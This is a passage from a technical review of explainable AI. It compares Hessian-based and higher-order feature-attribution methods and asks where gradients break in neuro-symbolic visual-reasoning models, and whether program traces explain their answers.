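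Integrated Hessians finds interactions that first-order scores conceal. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on the XOR function, whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. Integrated gradients gives the same scores when both inputs are off, and there are no effects, as when both are on and their effects cancel out. Integrated Hessians distinguishes the two cases by showing a negative interaction when both inputs are on. The language model DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" as positive, and Integrated Hessians found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A smaller convolutional network classified the sentence as negative and showed mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

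The researchers also built a regression task from 20 random pairwise interactions among ten inputs. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how fast the error grew. They claim their method did best for all five kinds of interaction they tried, though in the plot's caption they make an exception for an estimate of the Shapley interaction index, a much slower method that switches inputs on and off.

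Softplus can be inserted into a trained network without retraining. Janizek and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that the swap barely changes the outputs and first-order attributions when $\beta$ is large. However, a small $\beta$ makes computation easier. For a network with one layer and $d$ inputs, they prove that the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows at most in proportion to $d\beta^2$.

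### Smoothing the output

Softplus smooths each neuron separately, and the effect on the whole network is hard to predict. Torop and colleagues instead smooth the network's output $F(x)$ by averaging it over random shifts of the input, $h(x) = \mathbb{E}[F(x + \delta)]$, where $\delta$ is Gaussian. The average is smooth even where $F$ has kinks, and they call its Hessian SmoothHess. The averaging must come before the differentiation, because differentiating $F$ twice and then averaging gives zero.

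To compute the Hessian of an average, they extend Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables. With independent shifts of variance $\sigma^2$ in each input, it gives

$$\nabla^2 h(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla F(x + \delta)^{T}\big]$$

The procedure draws a random shift, computes the ordinary gradient at the shifted input, multiplies the shift by the gradient and averages the products over many draws. If the gradient tends to be larger for shifts in one direction, the function curves upwards in that direction. For a single ReLU at zero with $\sigma = 1$, half of the shifts are positive and give a slope of 1, and the other half give a slope of 0. The positive shifts average 0.8, so the estimate is 0.4, which is the exact curvature of the smoothed ReLU at that point.

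SmoothHess therefore needs first gradients. Torop and colleagues prove its formula for Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. These include ReLU networks but not thresholds. If $F$ is a threshold at zero, a Gaussian average with $\sigma = 1$ turns it into a smooth curve whose second derivative at $x = 1$ is −0.24. But the gradient of the threshold is zero at every shifted input, so SmoothHess gives an estimate of 0. Other versions of Stein's lemma use only the outputs at the shifted inputs, so they give perturbation estimates.

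The result also depends on the noise width $\sigma$. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (1, 1), the interaction is 0.22 with $\sigma = 1$, 0.06 with $\sigma = 0.3$ and practically zero with $\sigma = 0.1$, because so few shifts reach the kink. But $\sigma$ is easier to interpret than $\beta$ because it sets the size of the neighbourhood that the explanation describes.

Torop and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on the function $Kx_1x_2$, where $K$ is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant, so the average interaction at the centre is 2.5. SmoothHess gives about 2.5 at all but the smallest noise levels, while the softplus version is near that value only for a narrow range of $\beta$. They also used the gradient and Hessian of the smoothed function to predict the network's output at random points nearby. SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of data set,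 output and radius. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, its mean squared error at the smallest radius was 0.00098, compared with 0.0021 for softplus and 0.30 for the plain gradient. This was despite trying more than 100 settings for softplus and only three for SmoothHess. These tests show that the second-order description fits the network locally, but not that reading the interactions helps a person understand the network better.

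### T-NID and Taylor-CAM

Lerman and colleagues smooth the model before training. Their first method, T-NID, uses a network with GELU activations, which multiply $z$ by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. GELU is similar to ReLU but has derivatives of every order. T-NID computes mixed derivatives at four representative inputs (those closest to the mean, the minimum and the mode of the data, plus a random one) and averages them. The averages describe the GELU network and, if it has learned well, the data, but they don't explain an already deployed ReLU network.

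They tested T-NID on ten synthetic functions of ten variables whose true interactions are known. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that a true interaction ranks above a false one, where chance gives 0.5. For pairs, T-NID averaged 0.975, compared with 0.92 for NID, which infers interactions from a network's weights, and 0.892 for GLIDER, which uses mixed derivatives with softplus. GLIDER also uses derivatives but scored below NID, so derivatives alone do not explain T-NID's advantage over NID.

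The averages for interactions among three variables were 0.76 for T-NID and 0.08 for NID. They were 0.78 and 0.75 for interactions among four variables, and 0.97 and 0.92 among five. The three-way gap overstates the difference. Lerman and colleagues took as ground truth only the interactions that one of the two methods had found, so the scores are relative. They also explain that NID tends to find large groups and miss the smaller groups inside them. When they added a separate component for main effects to both networks, NID scored slightly higher than T-NID on four-way interactions, at 0.723 against 0.713.

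Taylor-CAM, their second method, extends Grad-CAM from single image regions to pairs. Grad-CAM scores how much a region matters, and Taylor-CAM differentiates that score with respect to the features of another region:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_m \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{IMP}(x_i)}{\partial x_{jm}}$$

Here $\mathrm{IMP}(x_i)$ is the Grad-CAM importance of region $i$, and $x_{jm}$ is the $m$-th feature of region $j$. A large value means that changing region $j$ would change how much region $i$ matters. The measure can be asymmetric. For example, the meaning of a yield sign may depend on a car, but not the reverse.

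They applied it to Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of simple images of six coloured shapes with questions about how the shapes relate. The model was a Relation Network, which compares image regions in pairs. For each question, they took 20 images for which the model had answered correctly, and counted a hit if the top-ranked pair overlapped the two relevant objects. For Grad-CAM, they used the two highest-scoring regions. In a separate study, ten people saw the four top-ranked results for an image and guessed which of the three questions the model had answered.

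| Question | Hits: Taylor-CAM | Hits: Grad-CAM | Hits: GLIDER | Guesses: Taylor-CAM | Guesses: Grad-CAM | Guesses: GLIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which shape is closest? | 90% | 35% | 60% | 76% | 44% | 38.9% |
| Which shape is furthest? | 55% | 50% | 35% | 55% | 14% | 38.9% |
| How many have the same shape? | 60% | 40% | 45% | 48.3% | 30% | 23.8% |

Each question had 20 images, so Taylor-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM on the second question is a single image. The first result is much stronger. Participants also guessed which coloured object the question was about. With Taylor-CAM they were right 40% of the time for green and 46.7% for pink, but 10% for purple and 15% for orange, which is below the roughly 17% expected from random guessing among six colours. The study measures whether people can recover the question from the pictures, and a picture could help them do so without matching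 what the network computed.

A test on toy road scenes comes closer to showing the model's own strategy. The task was to answer "stop" if a car and a red yield sign were both present. Taylor-CAM sometimes paired the sign with a car, as expected, and sometimes paired one car with all the others. Lerman and colleagues worked out that this happened because every object had its own colour, so if no car was red, the red object had to be the sign.

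They describe Taylor-CAM as "architecture agnostic", but it applies only to architectures that are differentiable enough times, and they had to change a standard ResNet-50 before using the method on photographs. A standard ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over the whole image and applies one linear layer, so every class score is a weighted sum of regional features with no interactions between regions. They replaced the averaging, which "yields no higher-order derivatives", with another convolutional layer and three hidden layers.

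### Interactions made by the output function

Lerman and colleagues state that softmax gives classifiers the necessary differentiability, and they prescribe GELU only for regression. Softmax is smooth, so the class probabilities of a ReLU network do have second derivatives, but those derivatives may not measure interactions inside the network.

An additive score makes a simple test. Let $s = x_1 + x_2$, in which the inputs plainly don't interact, and let the probability be $p = \sigma(s)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, the form that softmax takes with two classes. At (1, 1) the probability is 0.88, and the mixed derivative is

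$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} = p(1-p)(1-2p) \approx -0.08$$

The sigmoid alone produces this interaction. When the probability is near 1, it has little room to rise, so raising one input reduces the effect of the other. The interaction is +0.08 at (−1, −1) and 0 at (0, 0). Differentiating the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability) instead gives +0.105 at (1, 1). The same additive model can therefore have a zero, negative or positive interaction, depending on which output one differentiates.

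For any score $s$, the chain rule separates the two sources:

$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = \sigma''(s)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j} + \sigma'(s)\,\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

In a ReLU network the last term is zero, which leaves the product of two first-order gradients multiplied by a number that is the same for every pair of inputs. The matrix therefore ranks pairs by how sensitive the score is to each member separately. For $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the value at (1, 1) is −0.09, the same as for the additive score $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. This value is negative even though the two inputs reinforce each other in the ReLU and SmoothHess gives the score a positive interaction.

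The probability does show this interaction, so a user who cares about the probability itself may want to include it. But the interaction is no evidence that the network has combined the inputs. Torop and colleagues likewise note that finding interactions in raw scores or internal neurons requires smoothing even when softmax follows. Relation Networks normally use ReLUs, so Taylor-CAM's results on Sort-of-CLEVR may rest largely on combinations of first gradients if the derivatives there came from softmax. The hits would still count, but for a different reason from the one the method's derivation suggests.

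### When the Hessian changes the explanation

Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, worked out the Hessian of the loss for a ReLU classifier exactly. Near a given input the class scores are linear, and their gradients form the columns of a matrix $W$. If $p$ is the list of class probabilities, the Hessian is

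$$H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{T}\big)W^{T}$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. Only first gradients and probabilities enter the formula, so all the curvature comes from the softmax and the logarithm.

Singla and colleagues then asked whether including the Hessian $H$ changes an explanation. They looked for the small change to an image that raises the loss most, once with the gradient alone and once with the Hessian added. They prove that if the network is nearly certain and there are many classes, the Hessian has only one important direction, which is almost parallel to the gradient, so the two explanations nearly coincide. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the explanations were close at high confidence and differed at low confidence. They conjecture that the explanation with the Hessian is more faithful when the network is uncertain, but they judged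 the explanations by eye.

A later comparison doesn't support the conjecture, though it didn't test uncertain cases separately. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) compared the first-order and second-order versions on four image classifiers and two data sets, ImageNet and the bird photographs of CUB. It used ROAD, a test that replaces the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings and measures how much accuracy falls. The two versions had the same average score, to two decimal places, in all eight combinations of classifier and data set. On ImageNet with the VGG network, the second-order version took 2.44 seconds per image, compared with 0.04 for the first-order version. The test included only images that the models had classified correctly, which probably favours high-confidence cases.

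Mehrotra and colleagues' method, H-Sets, uses the Hessian of the raw class score, which avoids the softmax artefact but requires smoothing. They found that replacing ReLU with softplus produced noisy interaction patterns, so they chose a different replacement. Their printed formula takes values between 0 and 1, like a ReLU's slope rather than its output, so it presumably replaces the slope in the backward pass.

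The method starts from the pixel with the highest integrated-gradients score in a segment of the image. It computes the Hessian row for that pixel, adds every pixel whose entry exceeds 0.5, and repeats the search from the added pixels until the set holds 2,000 pixels (3,000 for birds). Because the threshold is positive, pairs that weaken each other never join a set. After building five sets, the method scores them with gradients along a path. Mehrotra and colleagues don't use the Hessian for the scores because it vanishes where the network has saturated.

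On ImageNet, H-Sets had ROAD scores of 0.26 to 0.38, compared with 0.06 to 0.30 for integrated gradients, and it scored highest in all eight combinations. On CUB, its margin over integrated gradients was smaller (0.60 to 0.65 against 0.56 to 0.61). Its maps were also sparse, though MoXI, which inserts and deletes image patches, was sparser in two cases.

It is less clear how much the Hessian contributes to these scores. Changing its threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 hardly affected them, but starting from random pixels lowered the score on CUB with VGG from 0.65 to 0.50, below the 0.61 of plain integrated gradients. The first-order starting point therefore accounts for a good part of the result. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with a quarter of a second or less for integrated gradients.

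### Third order and beyond

In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) extend the idea behind Integrated Hessians to any order. They treat attribution to input $i$ as an operation $A_i$ that turns one function into another. Applying two of these operations gives the second-order scores $A_iA_jF$, which match Integrated Hessians, and applying three gives scores for triples. The operations can be applied in any sequence without changing the result. Summing the scores over one index gives the scores one order below, so the scores at each order add up to the change in output. For an additive model, every score that mixes different inputs is zero.

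They tested the theory on 500 noisy samples from a function that contained the terms $3x_1x_2x_3$, $x_5x_6$ and $x_6x_7x_8$. They fitted a Gaussian process, a regression model that is usually smooth, and the third-order scores recovered the three-way terms. They also explained house prices in Taipei and found that distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude acted jointly. That model passes its result through a sigmoid-shaped output function, which may account for some of the joint effect, as in the additive example.

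Each higher order of derivative requires one more degree of smoothness. Squaring a ReLU removes the kink, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)^2$ has a usable Hessian. But its second derivatives jump from 0 to 2, and its third derivatives are zero on both sides of the jump. Differentiation therefore doesn't reveal the three-way interaction, even though the output rises from 0 to 1 only when all three inputs go from 0 to 1.

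The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten inputs form 45 pairs and 120 triples, while 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and almost four million groups of four. For an ordinary ImageNet picture, Torop and colleagues estimate that the Hessian alone has about $10^{10}$ entries. Singla and colleagues note that multiplying the Hessian by one chosen vector takes about as long as computing a gradient, so computing a few rows is practical even when computing the full matrix is not. H-Sets therefore computes rows only for selected pixels.

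T-NID limits the search by computing all pairs and then extending only the ten strongest groups at each order. The justification is that a three-way interaction can exist only if all three of its pairs interact. This is true of the function as a whole but can fail at a single input. At $x = (0, 0, 0)$, the function $x_1x_2x_3$ has a three-way interaction effect of 1 but pairwise effects of zero, so a search that started from the strongest pairs there could miss it. All three pairs can also interact without a three-way interaction, as in $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3$. H-Sets builds its sets by linking pairs, so a set of 2,000 pixels is a network of pairwise interactions, and the method does not check whether larger groups within it interact jointly.

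## Which neuro-symbolic and program-executing models block the gradient, and where?

The methods described so far explain models that are neural from end to end. A neuro-symbolic model joins neural networks to explicit symbols, rules or programs. The neural part usually turns raw input into symbols, such as a list of the objects in a photograph, and the symbolic part reasons about them. In many of these models, a program executor does the reasoning by running a program on the symbols. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (Sarkar et al., 2025) describes the result as an answer plus an explicit trace of the reasoning. The executor often blocks the gradient, but some executors let it through, and in several models another step blocks it first.

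### One question through NS-VQA

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduces NS-VQA, a model that keeps seeing, reading and reasoning entirely separate. It correctly answers 99.8% of questions about CLEVR, a data set of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. For example, it might be asked "How many red cubes are left of the sphere?" about a picture with four objects.

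A neural network called Mask R-CNN proposes regions that may contain an object, each with a confidence score and labels for the object's attributes. NS-VQA drops every proposal that scores below 0.9. Another network, ResNet-34, looks at each remaining region together with the whole picture and estimates where the object is. The result is an object table, simplified here to one coordinate:

| Object | Shape | Colour | Size | Material | Distance from left edge |
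|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sphere | Blue | Large | Metal | 5 |
| 2 | Cube | Red | Small | Rubber | 2 |
| 3 | Cube | Red | Large | Metal | 8 |
| 4 | Cube | Green | Small | Rubber | 3 |

A question parser turns the question into a program, one token at a time: `scene`, `filter_shape[sphere]`, `unique`, `relate_left`, `filter_color[red]`, `filter_shape[cube]`, `count`. The executor has a Python function for each token, and each function works on the previous one's result. `scene` returns all four objects, and the shape filter keeps object 1. `unique` turns this one-item list into a single object, and `relate_left` returns the objects to its left, 2 and 4. The colour filter keeps object 2, the next shape filter keeps it too, and `count` returns 1. If a function receives the wrong type of input, the executor raises an error flag and the model picks an answer at random.

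A derivative passes through only two of the steps:

| Step | Does a derivative pass? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels to label scores, confidence scores and positions | Yes | Neural networks compute them |
| Confidence score to keeping or dropping the object | No | Threshold at 0.9 |
| Label scores to labels | No | Argmax |
| Positions to "left of the sphere" | No | The comparison is a threshold |
| Words of the question to token probabilities | Yes, for the word embeddings | A neural network computes them |
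| Token probabilities to program | No | Choice from a list |
| Object table and program to answer | No | Python filters lists and counts what is left |

The table stores positions as continuous numbers, and each has a gradient with respect to the pixels. But `relate_left` blocks that gradient because it only checks which of two positions is smaller. Moving object 2 from 2 to 2.1, for example, changes nothing. A smooth executor would not be enough to restore the gradient, because the labels arrive without their scores.

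The parser also blocks the gradient between the tokens it writes. Each token is an input to the choice of the next, but the gradient of the probability of `count` is computed with the six earlier tokens held fixed, so it omits any effect that a word had by changing one of them. Because no derivative reaches the parser from the answer, Yi and colleagues used policy-gradient estimates for the part of its training that relied only on whether answers were right.

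### Explaining each side of the break

On the image side, the usual methods can still explain an object's label, though not the answer. The score for labelling object 2 "red" has a gradient with respect to the pixels, so one can compute a saliency map or integrated gradients for it. The NS-VQA detector scores 48 combinations of shape, material and colour, such as "blue rubber cube", so explaining "red" alone would require first adding up the probabilities of all the red combinations. On the question side, the probability of `relate_left` has a gradient with respect to the word embeddings, which could show whether the word "left" raised it.

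Behind the break, one can read the trace, edit the object table and rerun the program, or work out logically which entries determine the answer. For the question about red cubes, the answer of 1 follows from nine of the table's twenty entries: all four shapes, the positions of objects 1, 2 and 3, and the colours of objects 2 and 4. If those stay fixed, the other eleven can take any value without changing the answer. Object 3's colour doesn't matter because that cube is on the wrong side of the sphere, and object 4's position doesn't matter because object 4 is green.

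*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) turns this reasoning into a general procedure that needs no gradients. The procedure first finds a minimal set of symbols that guarantees the symbolic decision, then explains only those symbols, one at a time. In the paper's example, a network reads the digits of two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and a rule decides whether the first is greater. The leading digits alone determine the answer, because a first number starting with 0 is at most 3 and a second starting with 1 is at least 4. The procedure therefore ignores the other four digits and looks for pixels that explain why the network read a 0 and a 1 in the leading places.

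Those pixels form a minimal set that guarantees the label: as long as they keep their values, the network outputs the same digit however the other pixels change. A version that takes less computation guarantees this only for small changes to the other pixels. Both guarantees are stronger than what an attribution gives, but finding the set takes a lot of computation because the underlying problems are typically NP-hard. The set also shows which pixels suffice, but not how much each contributed. Paul and colleagues require each symbol to come from its own separate input, as with cropped images of single digits. NS-VQA doesn't meet that condition because its networks take the whole picture as input when they describe each object.

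### Discrete executors and code written by language models

NS-DR, a model that answers questions about videos of colliding objects, has the same kind of executor as NS-VQA. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Susskind, Arden and colleagues (2021) describe its operations as mostly arithmetic, Boolean logic and table lookups. They point out that the error in an answer therefore can't backpropagate to the part that recognises objects, which has to learn colours and shapes from labelled examples.

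More recent systems often replace the specially trained networks with a general language or vision-language model. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) calls this neuro-symbolic prompting. In response to a prompt, the model lists the symbols in an input, such as the objects in a picture, and a Python program computes the answer from the list. On CLEVR, the best prompted model was 15 percentage points more accurate than the best system with specially trained networks, but it was less accurate on three of the other four tasks. The tested models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

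Such a system blocks the gradient where NS-VQA does, and also at each token in the list of symbols. The list is now generated text, so each token is a choice from a vocabulary, and that choice influences the next. Users usually can't compute gradients for a proprietary model, because the company's servers return only text and perhaps some token probabilities. With an open model, they can use gradients to explain the probability of one token, such as "red" in the description of object 2, with the earlier tokens held fixed.

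In some systems, the language model also writes the formal problem. Stein and colleagues mention SatLM, which translates a problem into input for a constraint solver, and LLMFP, which turns a planning task into an optimisation problem for a discrete optimiser. Both the generated text and the solver block the gradient. The same applies to AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, and to agents that write proofs in Lean, a language that software can check. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives both as recent examples of neural generation with symbolic verification. A proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof, so its output has no gradient with respect to the proof's text.

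### A discrete program over neural modules

A neural module network keeps the discrete program but replaces the Python functions with small neural networks called modules. Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019), in *CLOSURE*, write a step with two inputs as

$$h_i = M_{p_i}(h_x, h_{l_i}, h_{r_i})$$

Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th token of the program, $M_{p_i}$ is the module for that token, $h_x$ represents the image, and $h_{l_i}$ and $h_{r_i}$ are the outputs of two earlier modules. For the question about red cubes, one module would produce a heat map of the sphere, the next would shift the heat to the left, and so on. A classifier turns the last output into a score for each possible answer.

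Every module in a module network is differentiable, so the score for the answer "1" has a gradient with respect to each pixel. Unlike with NS-VQA, a user can apply integrated gradients or Grad-CAM to the whole path from picture to answer. The gradient stops at the index $p_i$, which picks a module from a list. As with an if-branch, it covers the program that ran but not why that program was chosen. The earliest module network wrote its programs with a standard grammar parser and fixed rules. Its successor, N2NMN, learned to write them, but Berlot-Attwell (2021) explains in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* that it has to sample a discrete program before arranging the modules, and no derivative passes through the sampling.

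N2NMN's gradients can mislead anyone trying to explain the effect of the question's words, which influence the answer by two routes. Each module that processes the image also receives a weighted mixture of the word embeddings, and this route is differentiable. The words also determine which modules run, but that choice is not differentiable. The gradient with respect to the word "left" is therefore not zero, but it omits the word's effect on the program, as in the earlier example where one input bypassed the threshold.

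### Soft executors

The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, or NS-CL (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019), lets the gradient through the executor itself. It uses the same kind of program as NS-VQA, but its executor represents a set of objects as a list of probabilities, one for each object, and counts by adding them up. If the four objects have probabilities of 0.02, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.04 of being a red cube left of the sphere, the count is 1.04. Rounding that to 1 is a discrete step, but it comes last, so one can differentiate the unrounded sum like a class score. The gradient then runs from the sum back to the pixels, where making object 2 look slightly less red would slightly lower the sum.

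The gradient still breaks in two places. A separate, pretrained detector decides which objects exist, so an object it misses has no list entry through which to receive a derivative. The parser picks a discrete program, and Mao and colleagues train it with policy-gradient estimates. They also note that one can make the operations discrete again after training, as they are in NS-VQA. A user who deploys the discrete version but differentiates the soft one gets attributions for a function that did not produce the answer, although the two functions will often agree.

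Another option is to replace the executor with a neural network. The model in *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) also turns a picture into a table of objects, but a Set Transformer computes the answer from it, so integrated gradients can score the table's entries. Attention maps then link the table to the picture by showing the regions from which the model built each object's description. The combined explanation reaches the pixels, but completeness holds only between the answer and the table, because the attention maps are not attributions of the answer.

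The Neural State Machine uses vectors instead of a discrete program. Berlot-Attwell describes it as turning the question into a series of vectors that move attention around a graph of the objects in the picture. No step picks a program from a list, so the gradient can reach the words of the question. But the vectors don't have names such as `relate_left`, so a user can at best guess what a vector means from the words that received most attention when the model formed it.

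### Probabilistic and fuzzy logic

Some models apply rules that someone wrote in advance, so they need no parser to choose a program. DeepProbLog combines neural networks with a logic programming language, and Scallop combines them with a database query language. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepProbLog computes the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of symbols that agree with it. This sum is differentiable, so the gradient passes from the answer through the symbols to the input. The paper lists gradient-based tracing of predictions back to concepts as a benefit of such models. To answer free-form questions, however, these models would need something to choose the rules for each question, and that choice would again block the gradient.

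A model trained through differentiable operations can still use discrete steps to make predictions. Logic Tensor Networks turn rules into fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Gradient descent trains the network to produce outputs that satisfy these rules. To make a prediction, the model first picks the most probable combination of symbols with argmax and then looks for the label that fits it best. The training gradient does not explain that prediction, because the prediction depends on the probabilities in a different way.

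The Semantic Loss uses the rules only as a penalty during training. Afterwards, a neural network predicts the label by itself, so the gradient runs uninterrupted from the label to the pixels. But the prediction doesn't use the rules, so there is no symbolic reasoning to trace and the label may violate them. Abductive learning instead keeps discrete reasoning in the prediction, so the answer has no gradient with respect to the pixels. During training, it starts from the correct answer, finds the nearest set of symbols that would produce it, and uses those symbols as targets for the network.

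Marra and colleagues argue that, contrary to common belief, training does not require a differentiable symbolic part. Their examples are abductive learning and two methods from 2026, DPNL and EM-NeSy. DPNL computes the probability of an answer by a search that treats the symbolic function as a black box, yet this probability is differentiable with respect to the network's outputs. EM-NeSy infers which symbols probably led to the correct answer and trains the network on them. If this inference is exact, the result equals the gradient from differentiating through the whole model, but approximate inference gives a different one. Gradient-based explanation needs a derivative of the answer, which DPNL provides and abductive learning does not, even though abductive learning can train the network.

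| Model | Gradient from the answer to the input | Gradient from the answer to the choice of program or rules |
|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA, NS-DR | No, because the labels and the executor are discrete | No |
| Neuro-symbolic prompting, SatLM, LLMFP | No, it stops at the generated text and at the program or solver | No |
| AlphaProof, Lean-based agents | No, the checker only accepts or rejects | No |
| Neural module networks | Yes, for the program that ran | No, though N2NMN has a partial route through the word embeddings |
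| NS-CL | Yes, for detected objects and a soft executor | No |
| Neural State Machine | Yes, for detected objects | Yes, since it has no discrete program |
| DeepProbLog, Scallop, DPNL | Yes | Rules fixed in advance |
| EM-NeSy | Available if the inference is exact | Rules fixed in advance |
| Logic Tensor Networks | During training, but not for the final prediction | Rules fixed in advance |
| Abductive learning | No | Rules fixed in advance |
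| Semantic Loss | Yes, but the route contains no rules | Rules play no part in the prediction |

### Is the trace already the explanation?

Supporters of symbolic reasoning can reply that nobody needs a derivative through an executor, because its trace already explains the answer. *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (2019) comes close to this view. It argues that explainable models should contain the reasoning themselves, since an external explanation can misrepresent the model. Yi and colleagues claim that program execution offers "full transparency".

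They have a good case as far as the executor is concerned. The trace for the question about red cubes lists every operation in order with its result, and it is exact because it records the computation itself. It needs no baseline or smoothing parameter. Anyone can check it, correct a wrong label and run the program again. It can also show that the model reached a right answer in the wrong way. When Yi and colleagues compared NS-VQA with an earlier module network, the earlier model tended to produce long, incorrect programs that happened to give the right answer. Mao and colleagues describe the same problem in training, where a program that looks left of the cube instead of left of the sphere may find the same red object in a particular picture.

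Marra and colleagues accept much of the argument. They say that neuro-symbolic models can typically count as "interpretable by design" when the symbolic reasoning is of limited complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. The complexity condition excludes quite a lot, since they also praise solvers that handle problems with millions of variables, and nobody could follow a trace of such a computation. Even when both conditions hold, they add, the trace is faithful only to the symbolic computation and doesn't explain how the neural part produced its symbols.

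Yi and colleagues found an example of this gap in their own model. They trained it on a version of CLEVR in which every cube was grey, blue, brown or yellow and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan. It answered 99.8% of questions correctly on new pictures of the same kind, but only 63.9% when the cubes and cylinders swapped colours, because the scene parser had learned to recognise shapes by their colour. Such a parser would tend to list a red cube as a cylinder, so the count of red cubes would be too low. Every line of the trace would be correct given the table, but the trace would not show that the label "cylinder" came from the colour red. They confirmed the cause by training a separate shape recogniser on greyscale images, which raised accuracy on the swapped colours to 98.4%. A saliency map might not have revealed the problem either, because the pixels that show an object's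 colour are largely the same ones that show its shape.

The trace is even less reliable in module networks, because a module is named for its intended operation and may have learned a different one. Berlot-Attwell gives the example of a "left of" module that also receives the words of the question. It could learn to find objects that are both on the left and red, leaving the colour filter with nothing to do. Bahdanau and colleagues tested a module network on questions that combined familiar phrases in new ways, and it often did badly even when they supplied the correct programs. Modules that performed the operations they were named for should have handled these questions. Other researchers cited by Berlot-Attwell brought modules' behaviour closer to their names by restricting their design or training them on correct intermediate results, which reduces flexibility or requires extra labels.

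### Symbols with unintended meanings

The names of symbols can mislead in the same way. Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a model predicting the right labels and obeying the rules while connecting its symbols to the wrong things in the world. Their main example is a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The model learns only from whether stopping was correct. A model that represents pedestrians as red lights always makes the same decision as one that tells them apart, so neither its accuracy nor its compliance with the rule reveals the mistake.

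The trace for a picture of a pedestrian then gives a red light as the reason for stopping. This is faithful to the symbolic computation, even though the picture shows no red light. The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the symbols with another rule, such as one that lets an emergency vehicle cross a red light if no pedestrian is in the way. The model would classify the pedestrian as a red light, and the vehicle would drive on.

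Marra and colleagues describe an even simpler shortcut. A model receives three images of handwritten digits, and the only constraint is that the first two digits must add up to the third. The model can always satisfy this constraint by classifying every image as 0.

A gradient with respect to the symbols doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the network gives the picture of the pedestrian a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If it treats the two as independent, the probability of stopping is $1 - 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.92$. Its derivative is 0.8 with respect to the red light and 0.1 with respect to the pedestrian, so the gradient points to the wrong symbol, as the trace does. The gradient with respect to the pixels could be more useful, because the mismatch would be visible if it highlighted the pedestrian while the symbol was "red light". This is a practical reason to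 want a derivative that reaches the input, though it depends on how accurate the pixel scores are.

Reasoning shortcuts can arise when nobody labels the symbols directly, but whether they do also depends on the rules, the training data, the functions the network can learn and the training objective. NS-VQA's scene parser learned from 4,000 annotated pictures, so its confusion of colour and shape was ordinary data bias, not a reasoning shortcut. NS-CL had no labels for colours or shapes and learned them from questions and answers alone, yet it classified objects' attributes with about 99% accuracy. CLEVR questions ask about each attribute in many combinations, which makes it hard for a network to swap meanings and still answer correctly.

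Stein and colleagues looked for wrong symbols in Scallop, which had also learned without labels for its symbols. Among inputs that Scallop answered correctly and a prompted Gemini model answered incorrectly, Scallop's symbols were also correct for 14% of them on CLEVR, 16% on identifying plants from pictures of leaves, and none on a task about family relationships. In one family story, Scallop reached the correct answer from the invented fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son. These figures look worse than the overall rate would, because the selection leaves out all the inputs that both systems answered correctly. The leaf result also relies on human judges who often disagreed, and their agreement on leaf texture was barely above chance.

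### What the trace leaves unanswered

Even when the symbols are correct and mean what they should, a trace omits several things a user may want to know, including how close the model came to a different answer. In the picture with four objects, the detector may have scored red far above every other color for object 2, or only slightly above brown. The table contains "red" in both cases.

The trace omits objects that the detector dropped. If there were another red cube left of the sphere and its proposal scored 0.89, NS-VQA would remove it before the program started. The count would be 1 instead of 2, and the trace would show no error. The trace also starts from a finished program, so it doesn't show which words of the question led the parser to choose `relate_left`. This gap is larger when a language model writes the code, because the program may contain most of the reasoning.

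The trace also doesn't show which pixels determined the answer. It narrows the search to the table entries the answer depends on, and a gradient method can show which pixels led the model to label object 2 red and which led it to label the object a cube. But combining these maps into one map for the answer requires a weight for each label, measuring how much the count depends on that label's score. The chain rule supplies these weights in a differentiable model, but in NS-VQA they are all zero, even though changing object 2's label from red to green would change the count from 1 to 0.

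## Can the discrete step be replaced by a smooth one?

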